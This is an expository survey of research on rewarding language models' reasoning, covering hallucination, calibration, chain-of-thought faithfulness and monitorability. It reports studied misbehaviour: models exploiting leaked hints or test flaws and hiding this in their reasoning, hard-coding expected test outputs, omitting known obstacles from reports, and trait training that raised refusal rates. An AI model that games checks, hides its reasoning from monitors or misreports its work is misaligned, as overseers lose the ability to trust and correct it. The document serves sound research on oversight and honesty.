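In addition to the right conclusion, a tenant who asks a model about withholding rent needs a sound argument, citations to laws that exist, and a clear indication of any uncertainty. Researchers measure these three properties separately because a model can do well on one and badly on another. Rewards for the final answer can also improve some of them, so process feedback has to outperform the best of those rewards to justify the resources it requires.

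### Sound reasoning behind right answers

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a language model with 70 billion parameters to solve grade-school word problems. Some versions learned by imitating human worked solutions, which count as process feedback because they cover every step. Others were given only five worked examples and then learned from their own attempts. For each test problem, each version generated 96 solutions, and the researchers selected one by majority vote or with a reward model. Annotators then checked the solutions with correct answers for mistakes in reasoning.

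| What the model learned from | What picked the solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Its own solutions that an outcome reward model preferred | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
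| Human solutions, then its own that an outcome reward model preferred | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then its own steps that a PRM preferred | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two versions got about the same number of answers wrong, but the one trained only on final answers had much more faulty reasoning. In one example, a man uses six face masks a day, and the question is how many he uses in two days. The model correctly multiplied six by two, but its explanation was that "there are 2 days in a day".

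The paper's headline result is a fall in faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%. The 14.0% comes from an earlier model by other researchers, and the 3.4% from a version whose reward model learned only from final answers. The version with step labels reached 3.8%. Each rate is based on 200 correct answers, and the annotators often disagreed. The 3.4% would be 0% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 6.8% if one was enough. Training the reward model on final answers and training it on step labels are therefore effectively tied.

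The outcome reward model did so well because it had learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They also warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the outcome, as when a model manipulates a user into reporting more satisfaction.

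This matters for RLVR, which most resembles the versions with the most faulty reasoning. It rewards right answers directly and usually has no learned reward model to check the steps. Proof graders, such as the one in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, and rubrics for the reasoning are meant to supply that check. But a step reward improves reasoning only if it measures whether the steps are sound, which Palandye, Glick and Kaul's reward for matching calculations did not.

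### Do reasoning models invent more?

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six ordinary models with reasoning models built from the same or similar starting points, such as DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning models gave more false answers on all three tests of factual accuracy. However, in four of the six pairs, the reasoning model was trained to imitate R1's solutions and had no reinforcement learning of its own. In one of the tests, models choose which of two answers is true, so it measures judgement more than invention.

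Li and Ng blame the outcome reward. If a model gets a question right once in a hundred attempts, it learns nothing from 99 of them and gets a large update from the other. The standard deviation of the update is then about ten times its average. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never gets a reward, so training doesn't push it toward a different one. These arguments explain why training can be unstable or get stuck on hard questions, but they don't show that it makes a model state more falsehoods than before.

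Later experiments give mixed results. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Base scored slightly higher on three factual tests after training with ordinary GRPO. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested small reasoning models on questions about a supplied passage. GRPO raised the share of answers that the passage supported from 66.2% to 77.3% for one model but lowered it from 90.1% to 81.8% for another.

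Newer and larger models also provide some evidence. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) scored the company's models on truthfulness and six other traits. The average score across the seven traits rose from o3 (April 2025) to GPT-5 Thinking and again to GPT-5.5 Thinking (April 2026). These models differ in many ways, and OpenAI wrote the test, but the trend suggests that reasoning models don't have to become less truthful as they improve.

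### Checking every sentence against a source

Li and Ng's own method, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), treats each sentence of the reasoning as a step. A language model compares the sentence with evidence, such as text from Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if it follows from the evidence, −1 if it contradicts the evidence and 0 otherwise. The reward for a response with $N$ sentences is

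$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{fact}}(z_j)$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $z_j$ is the $j$-th sentence. Suppose response A gives the right answer, but two of its ten sentences follow from the evidence and five contradict it. It scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Response B gives a wrong answer, but eight of its ten sentences follow from the evidence and none contradict it, so it scores 0.8. The policy can therefore earn more for a well-supported wrong answer than for a badly supported right one.

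FSPO also flips the sign of the advantage for some sentences. In a response with an advantage of +1.73, a sentence that contradicts the evidence gets −1.73, and in a response with an advantage of −0.58, a sentence that the evidence supports gets +0.58. This gives the policy a separate signal for each sentence, but it also rewards true statements that don't help answer the question.

Li and Ng report that their method, FSPO, reduces invented facts and improves mathematics, but Hu and colleagues got weaker results with it. When they used FSPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, the model averaged 43.85 across seven tests, compared with 43.77 with GRPO. FSPO was 1.2 points ahead on the three factual tests and slightly behind on the four mathematics tests. Researchers may put less effort into tuning a competing method than their own, so this probably isn't the best that FSPO can do.

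Nie and colleagues developed a more elaborate method, FaithRL, to reduce statements in the reasoning that a supplied passage doesn't support. Such statements are very common in small models. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answered questions about news articles, the passage supported 67.4% of its final answers, but only 6% of its chains of thought were fully supported. Many of the unsupported sentences had little to do with the answer. When the researchers counted only the steps that mattered most, 39.1% of the chains were fully supported.

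During training, a small classifier checks each sentence against the passage. If it finds an unsupported one, the program cuts the response there and has the policy write a new continuation. Both versions enter the GRPO group. If the original response earns −1 and the new one earns +1, their shared opening averages 0, the original continuation gets −1, and the new continuation gets +1. The policy can then learn which continuation was better without a separate score for each step.

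FaithRL adds direct rewards for sentences too. If the answer is wrong, every token gets −1. If the answer is right, each supported sentence gets +1 and each unsupported one gets −1. Nie and colleagues noticed that this led the policy to write sentences that were true but added nothing. They therefore subtract 0.2 from the reward when a supported sentence closely resembles an earlier one, 0.4 for the next sentence that resembles the same one, and so on, so the fifth repeat earns nothing.

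They trained on 8,000 questions and tested on five sets of questions with passages. A language model judged whether the passage supported each answer. The last column measures how closely the answer matched the reference:

| Model and training | Supported answers | Match with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, no further training | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 77.3% | 38.7 |
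| FSPO | 69.5% | 54.2 |
| FaithRL without new continuations | 67.2% | 54.3 |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, no further training | 90.1% | 69.3 |
| GRPO | 81.8% | 69.9 |
| FSPO | 90.2% | 69.5 |
| FaithRL | 91.5% | 73.7 |

FaithRL did best on both measures. For Qwen3-1.7B, it also used less GPU time than GRPO (29.3 hours compared with 35.6) because its responses were much shorter. Little other evidence for process feedback takes computation into account.

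Most of the benefit depended on comparing continuations. Without this comparison, the first model's answers were no better supported than after FSPO, and less well supported than after plain GRPO. The GRPO baseline also looks weak, because the first model's match with the reference fell by 6 points even though GRPO rewarded right answers. A better-tuned outcome reward might have narrowed the gap.

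The reasoning also improved. On the news questions, the share of unsupported sentences in the first model's reasoning fell from 21.0% to 7.5% when its answer was right, and from 40.6% to 13.9% when it was wrong. By contrast, GRPO made the reasoning less well supported during training, though the final answers became better supported. An outcome reward can therefore make answers look more trustworthy while the reasoning behind them gets worse.

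Nie and colleagues argue that unsupported statements in a model's reasoning are dangerous even when its answer is right. They had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on these statements, and the original model gave answers that the passage didn't support to 59.5% of them. But they had five questions written for each case and kept the one that caused the most errors, so this figure is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user would see.

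These methods need a source that contains the relevant facts. To advise the tenant, someone would first have to find the right statute and check that it was current. Even then, a sentence can agree with the source and still be useless advice. The largest model Nie and colleagues trained had 1.7 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that their results don't establish whether the method works for dialogue or long-form writing.

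### Invented facts and lost usefulness in agents

An agent can also invent things about its tools, for example by relying on a tool that doesn't exist. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents with rubrics that covered the choice of tools, the information passed to them, the final response and helpfulness. Programs checked every criterion except whether the agent refused, which a model judged. Agents also lost 0.6 points for leaving out their reasoning, because they could otherwise skip it to avoid breaking the safety rules.

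On a test of hallucination in tool use, training with a rubric-based reward raised Qwen3-8B's score from 33.6 to 61.6. A simpler reward, based on a safety model's judgement of whether the agent's behaviour was safe, raised it to 56.3. For Qwen3-14B, the rubric raised the score from 42.1 to 58.6, and the simpler reward to 57.3. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require detailed feedback on the agent's actions.

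All of this training made the Qwen agents somewhat less useful. On a standard test of calling the right function, Qwen3-8B fell from 83.7% to 79.5% with the rubric and to 79.2% with the safety model. A likely cause is the training data, since 2,000 of the 2,353 tasks were harmful requests. In contrast, the rubric raised GLM-4.7-Flash's function-calling score from 68.4% to 71.0%, while the simpler rewards made that model unusable.

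### Known facts that go wrong during reasoning

A model may get a fact wrong while reasoning even though it answers correctly when asked about that fact directly. Hu and colleagues tested this on 2,500 questions. When a small Qwen3 model gave a wrong answer, a much larger one looked for the faulty step. If the step contained a factual error, the larger model turned it into a separate question for the small model. In nearly 70% of the cases with errors, the small model answered this separate question correctly.

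This suggests that many such errors don't come from missing knowledge, although the 70% may be too high. A model that gets a fact right only half the time would pass half these checks by luck. The questions also came from a dataset that Hu and colleagues use for mathematics training, so many of the facts are probably mathematical.

If the model usually knows the fact, its other responses can help find the mistake. For each reasoning step, the policy judges whether each of the other responses in the group supports the step, contradicts it or does neither. Responses with correct answers count for more. Steps that agree with the other responses get more credit if their own response has a positive advantage, and less blame if it has a negative one.

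The method needs no outside source of facts, but it can't correct a misconception that most of the responses share. Its clearest gain was in mathematics, where Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME after training with it, compared with 8 after GRPO. On HaluEval, one of the factual tests, the model scored 52.4, compared with 51.1 for GRPO and 54.3 for FSPO. Agreement between responses therefore seems a weaker check on facts than comparison with a source, at least on this test.

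### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else encourages guessing. If a model has a 5% chance of getting a question right, guessing earns 0.05 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. The reward also doesn't depend on how confident the model sounds. "It is certainly Lisbon" and "It may be Lisbon" earn the same reward, so the model has no incentive to warn a user when it is unsure.

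Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR, asks the model to state its confidence along with its answer. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

Suppose an answer is right 40% of the time. If the model states a confidence of 0.4, it earns 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 when right and −0.16 when wrong, for an average of 0.16. If it states 1.0, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of −0.2. For an answer that is right with probability $p$, the average reward is

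$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right, and gets more reward when that chance is higher. Both parts of the reward are necessary, because with the squared error alone, the model could get the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Under RLCR, that answer gets 0, which is less than the 0.16 for its best answer with an accurate confidence.

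As with forecasts, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can distort this reward. If two responses give this answer with confidences of 0.4 and 0.1, training favours the confidence of 0.1, which is too low, because it scores higher 60% of the time.

TruthRL, another 2025 method, gives separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and admissions of uncertainty. Hu and colleagues say it substantially reduces invented answers across tasks. If these rewards are 1, −1 and 0, an answer with a 40% chance of being right earns −0.2 on average, so the model does better to abstain. It should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. If the reward for a wrong answer were −3, the threshold would be 75%. Developers can set the threshold by choosing the penalty, but a higher threshold will leave more users without an answer.

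The third reward also lets GRPO learn from problems the policy can't solve. If seven of eight responses are wrong and one abstains, a right-or-wrong reward gives all eight 0, and the policy learns nothing. If wrong answers get −1 and abstaining gets 0, the abstaining response has an advantage of about +2.65. But if all eight responses abstain, they all get 0, so the policy won't learn to answer that question even if it could often get it right.

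Neither method scores reasoning steps. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues' forecasting model, trained with a reward based only on actual outcomes, also became better calibrated than o1. So for questions with a known answer, a better outcome reward can improve calibration without process feedback.

Sound reasoning may still make it easier to tell which answers to trust. Uesato and colleagues let their models skip the 30% of problems with the lowest reward-model scores. This cut the error rate about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%, for a model that had imitated human solutions, but only about threefold for the model trained on final answers alone. They suggest that a reward model can judge an answer more reliably when the steps leading to it are sound, but they didn't test this. Training the reward model on step labels rather than final answers made little difference.

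A single confidence figure isn't very informative for open-ended advice. If a model gives its plan for a patient a confidence of 0.4, the doubt could be about the diagnosis, the drug or the patient's wishes. LoVeC, which Nie and colleagues describe, instead trains models to state a confidence for each sentence. A sentence about a drug's side effects can be right or wrong even if the plan as a whole has no agreed answer.

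### Rewarding honesty in open-ended conversations

Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded honesty and caution directly, without needing a known answer. They wrote descriptions of 15 "beneficial traits", including being truthful, expressing uncertainty and staying open to correction. A language model then generated difficult conversations in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering, each with criteria for a good response. The criteria apply to what the model tells the user, not to the steps of its reasoning.

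Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with these conversations. They compared the resulting model with one trained on only ordinary data, using the same amount of computation. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which included tests of deception, reward hacking and medical advice. Across all 53, it scored an average of 9.1 points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and scores on three evaluations were significantly worse.

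In the examples, the two models differed in both invented facts and confidence. A student who had lost the data from a lab experiment asked for something honest to hand in. The ordinary model supplied typical values labelled as illustrative, while the trait-trained model advised against inventing numbers and suggested an incomplete report. Another user described itchy eyes every spring and demanded a definite diagnosis. The ordinary model said it was classic hay fever, while the trait-trained model said allergies were the most likely cause but it couldn't be certain.

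As a control, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model given trait rewards improved on seven. The reward therefore mattered more than the conversations. The improvement also extended to other fields. A model that received trait rewards only for health conversations did better on 17 of 19 evaluations, including ones about cheating on programming tasks.

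This broad improvement came with more refusals. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, where refusing is sometimes right, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Refusals don't explain most of the gains, because the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases that neither model refused.

The gains were smaller on prompts from real use, averaging 3.6 points across 16 evaluations. The trait-trained model also scored 7.1 points higher on a software engineering test, which is surprising because its training replaced ordinary data with conversations about honesty and caution. Some of the difference between the two models may therefore come from random variation between training runs, and repeating the runs would show how much.

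## Whether rewarded reasoning remains an honest record

A chain of thought can contain only sound steps and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 24 and includes a note that the answer key says 408. The model copies 408 from the note, then writes that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the total is 408. This reasoning is valid because the steps support the answer, but it is not faithful because it leaves out the note that produced the answer.

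Reasoning can also be faithful but invalid. If a model reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes and writes that step down, it has accurately reported a bad method. Someone who only needs the product of 17 and 24 can check the steps without knowing whether the model used them, but a developer who wants to know whether a model relied on a leaked answer, a user's opinion or a gap in the tests needs the reasoning to be faithful.

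### Adding a hint

To test faithfulness, researchers often ask a model the same question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the model acknowledges this in its chain of thought. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which the model acknowledges the hint's influence.

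Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards made the reasoning modestly more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off. When training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time. An outcome reward is the same whether or not the model mentions the hint, so it does not encourage disclosure.

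Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

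| What the hint claimed | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorization | 79.4% |

The models were worst at acknowledging social pressure. This is a problem in ordinary use because users state opinions far more often than they provide leaked answer keys.

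These figures don't show that reasoning became more faithful between 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and the hosted model may have changed. Classifying the same responses by a second method raised Young's overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

Young also searched for keywords and found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select an option, so many final answers may have contained little explanation. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

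### Removing steps

Researchers can also test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the written reasoning probably didn't produce it.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned the first version into a score. They cut a chain of $T$ tokens after each token $k$ and calculate $p_k$, the probability that the model would then give its eventual answer. The score is the average difference between these probabilities and the probability after the full chain:

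$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} D_{\text{JS}}(p_k, p_T)$$

Here $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and, with base-2 logarithms, at most 1. If the probability is 0.9 throughout the chain, CIR is 0, because the model's answer was settled before the reasoning began. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the chain and 0.9 for the second half, CIR is about 0.27.

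A second score, sufficiency, measures whether the reasoning is clear enough for someone else to follow. A verifier model reads the reasoning with the answer removed, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning passes if the verifier reaches the same answer both times.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. On one matrix task, accuracy could improve even as the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On tasks where both scores ended very low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

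A low CIR doesn't prove dishonesty. A model that can name the capital of France without reasoning may state this in its reasoning text. But reasoning text that doesn't affect the answer is poor evidence of how the model reached it.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, combine these ideas into three conditions. The reasoning must be sufficient to determine the answer, it must be complete, so that the prompt adds almost no further information about the answer, and it must be necessary, so that changing the reasoning changes the answer. With prompt $P$, chain of thought $C$ and answer $A$, completeness means that

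$$I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$$

where $I$ measures how much the prompt reveals about the answer to someone who already knows the reasoning. This detects a model that changes its answer to match a hint while its reasoning stays the same. But it can miss the multiplication example. The written steps lead to 408, so the prompt adds nothing, and if the model's answer really depends on those steps, the chain meets all three conditions without mentioning the note.

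The researchers checked their measures on questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and a distilled DeepSeek model in 54.3%. Most of the measures they compared ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but one necessity measure reversed the order. With only two models, a measure has a 50% chance of ranking them correctly by luck.

### The case against rewarding the reasoning

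A grader that scores a chain of thought sees only the text, so the policy can raise its score by reasoning better or by writing something that only looks better. If it learns to do the latter, the text becomes weaker evidence of how it reasoned. Developers already train final answers to please users and graders, so reasoning that no grader scores may contain things that training has removed from the answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from many institutions, warns that the ability to monitor models through their reasoning may be fragile and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

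Suppose GRPO samples two responses that both copy an answer from a leaked key, but only one mentions the key. A grader that penalizes suspicious reasoning gives the response that mentions it 0 and the other 1, so their advantages are −1 and +1. Because both responses used the key, the update teaches the policy to stop mentioning it, not to stop using it. In experiments, OpenAI researchers found that a model trained against suspicious reasoning can keep misbehaving without revealing it in its reasoning.

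The pressure can also be indirect. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, trained models in a programming environment where they learned to exploit flaws in the tests. The reasoning was unfaithful in a run with a KL penalty and faithful in a run without one. This may be because the penalty discourages unusual text, such as an open plan to cheat. The researchers call the work preliminary, and the difference between the two runs could have other causes.

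### Does the objection apply to correct steps?

Defenders of process rewards can reply that a grader can check whether 17 × 4 is 68, even though it can't check a claim such as "I did not use the key". To keep improving its score for arithmetic from a competent grader, a policy eventually has to get the arithmetic right. On this view, the objection applies mainly to penalties for suspicious content and much less to rewards for steps that a grader can verify.

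Some evidence supports part of this reply. *GRACE* (2026) trained Qwen3 models to answer questions about supplied text. When the reward covered only the answer, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers improved, but its steps' average score for agreement with the text fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a process reward improved both the answers and the steps compared with rewarding the answer alone, in the larger models too. The paper calls steps "faithful" when they agree with the source, which is a form of validity. A model could still write fully supported steps after getting its answer some other way.

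Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues come closer to testing honesty. They added CIR and sufficiency to the reward, and both scores rose without loss of accuracy. This shows that a reward on reasoning doesn't have to make the text irrelevant to the answer. But the researchers rewarded the same scores they used to measure success, and a policy could raise CIR just by stating its conclusion only at the end.

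Another problem with the reply is that a reward for valid steps can discourage disclosure by accident. In the multiplication example, "the note says 408, so I will answer 408" is an honest account but a poor derivation. A grader looking for sound mathematics will prefer a response that leaves out the note and shows the multiplication, so training favours the less faithful response even though nobody has penalized suspicious content.

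This problem should be smaller when the model must work through the steps to reach the answer, because better steps then improve the process that produces the answer. It should be larger when the prompt offers a shortcut, or when the model already leans towards a conclusion, as it may on a legal or political question. None of these experiments establishes how large the effect is. One could test this directly by training two copies of a model, one with rewards for valid steps and one without, and comparing how often each acknowledges hints that changed its answer.

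### What each design costs

Rewarding only the answer is the cheapest option and puts no direct pressure on the reasoning, but it lets faulty steps through. The evidence from frontier models is mixed. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour, including misbehaviour, from its reasoning and actions. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor, so a developer can make monitoring easier by replacing a larger model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax".

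By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than before, often because it was shorter or nearly empty. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI was confident that changes to the model's architecture had not caused this. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, later described an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra that named architecture as a factor, along with training methods and pressure to save computation. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward is therefore not enough to keep it informative, because a model may need to write less of it down.

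Rewarding valid steps requires the same labels, graders and computation as PRMs, and it risks making the reasoning less faithful. *DeepSeekMath-V2* uses a compromise for proofs, grading only the argument that the model presents after it has finished thinking. This gives readers an argument they can check, and the reward puts no direct pressure on the earlier thinking. But the same parameters produce both texts, so habits the model learns in one may spread to the other.

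OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) lists hiding the reasoning from graders as one of the company's practices. A grader that can't see the reasoning can't reward a sound method or penalize a lucky guess unless the difference shows in the response. The rule is also hard to enforce. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought during some training of released models. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research reviewed the analysis and mostly agreed with it. The finding suggests that limited exposure may do little harm, but it is weak evidence about the effects of a reward that deliberately targets the reasoning throughout training.

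Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that Anthropic relies little on the chain of thought to argue that its models are safe, so the mistake matters less to that argument. OpenAI relies more on the chain of thought. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

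Jia, Benton and Easley leave the reward unchanged and modify the update. In one version, the algorithm blocks the training signal that would strengthen direct connections from the prompt to the answer, so that learning has to go through the reasoning. No grader reads the chain of thought. In experiments with models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, these changes made shortcuts more visible in the reasoning and, in some settings, also reduced the influence of wrong hints. Blocking this signal takes extra computation and memory, but another version of the method avoids most of that overhead.

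### Rewarding a separate confession

Developers can also reward honesty in a separate report. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models to write a "confession" after the main answer, with a reward that depends only on whether the confession is honest. Suppose a model passes a programming test by storing the expected outputs, and receives a reward of 1 for the answer. If admitting this reduced the reward, the model would learn to deny it. With separate rewards, the model keeps the reward for its answer and receives more for admitting what it did.

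*Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the confessions missed little of the misbehaviour they were meant to reveal. The paper also describes a related method in which models learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions and then became more likely to admit hidden objectives. This is encouraging because developers can't write training examples for every kind of misconduct.

A confession requires extra text and a judge to score it, and the judge has to be able to find out what happened. If the judge can't detect that the program stores the expected outputs, it may reward a denial. Training the confession also changes the parameters that write the main answer, so it could make those answers worse. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting honest reporting in a small add-on that is switched off while the model does its ordinary work.

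Asking a model for a report without training it to be honest in that report may achieve little. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) had a model fill in a structured record alongside its answer, in a scenario about hiding an unfinished tool call, and the record mirrored the answer. Even the newest models do not always report candidly. According to the system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

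Even an honest confession doesn't show that a model's reasoning is faithful. If a model reports that it stored the test outputs, a judge can verify this in the code and reward the report. It is much harder to establish whether a user's opinion influenced the model's advice about an operation, and a judge that doesn't know can't reward the model for reporting it truthfully.
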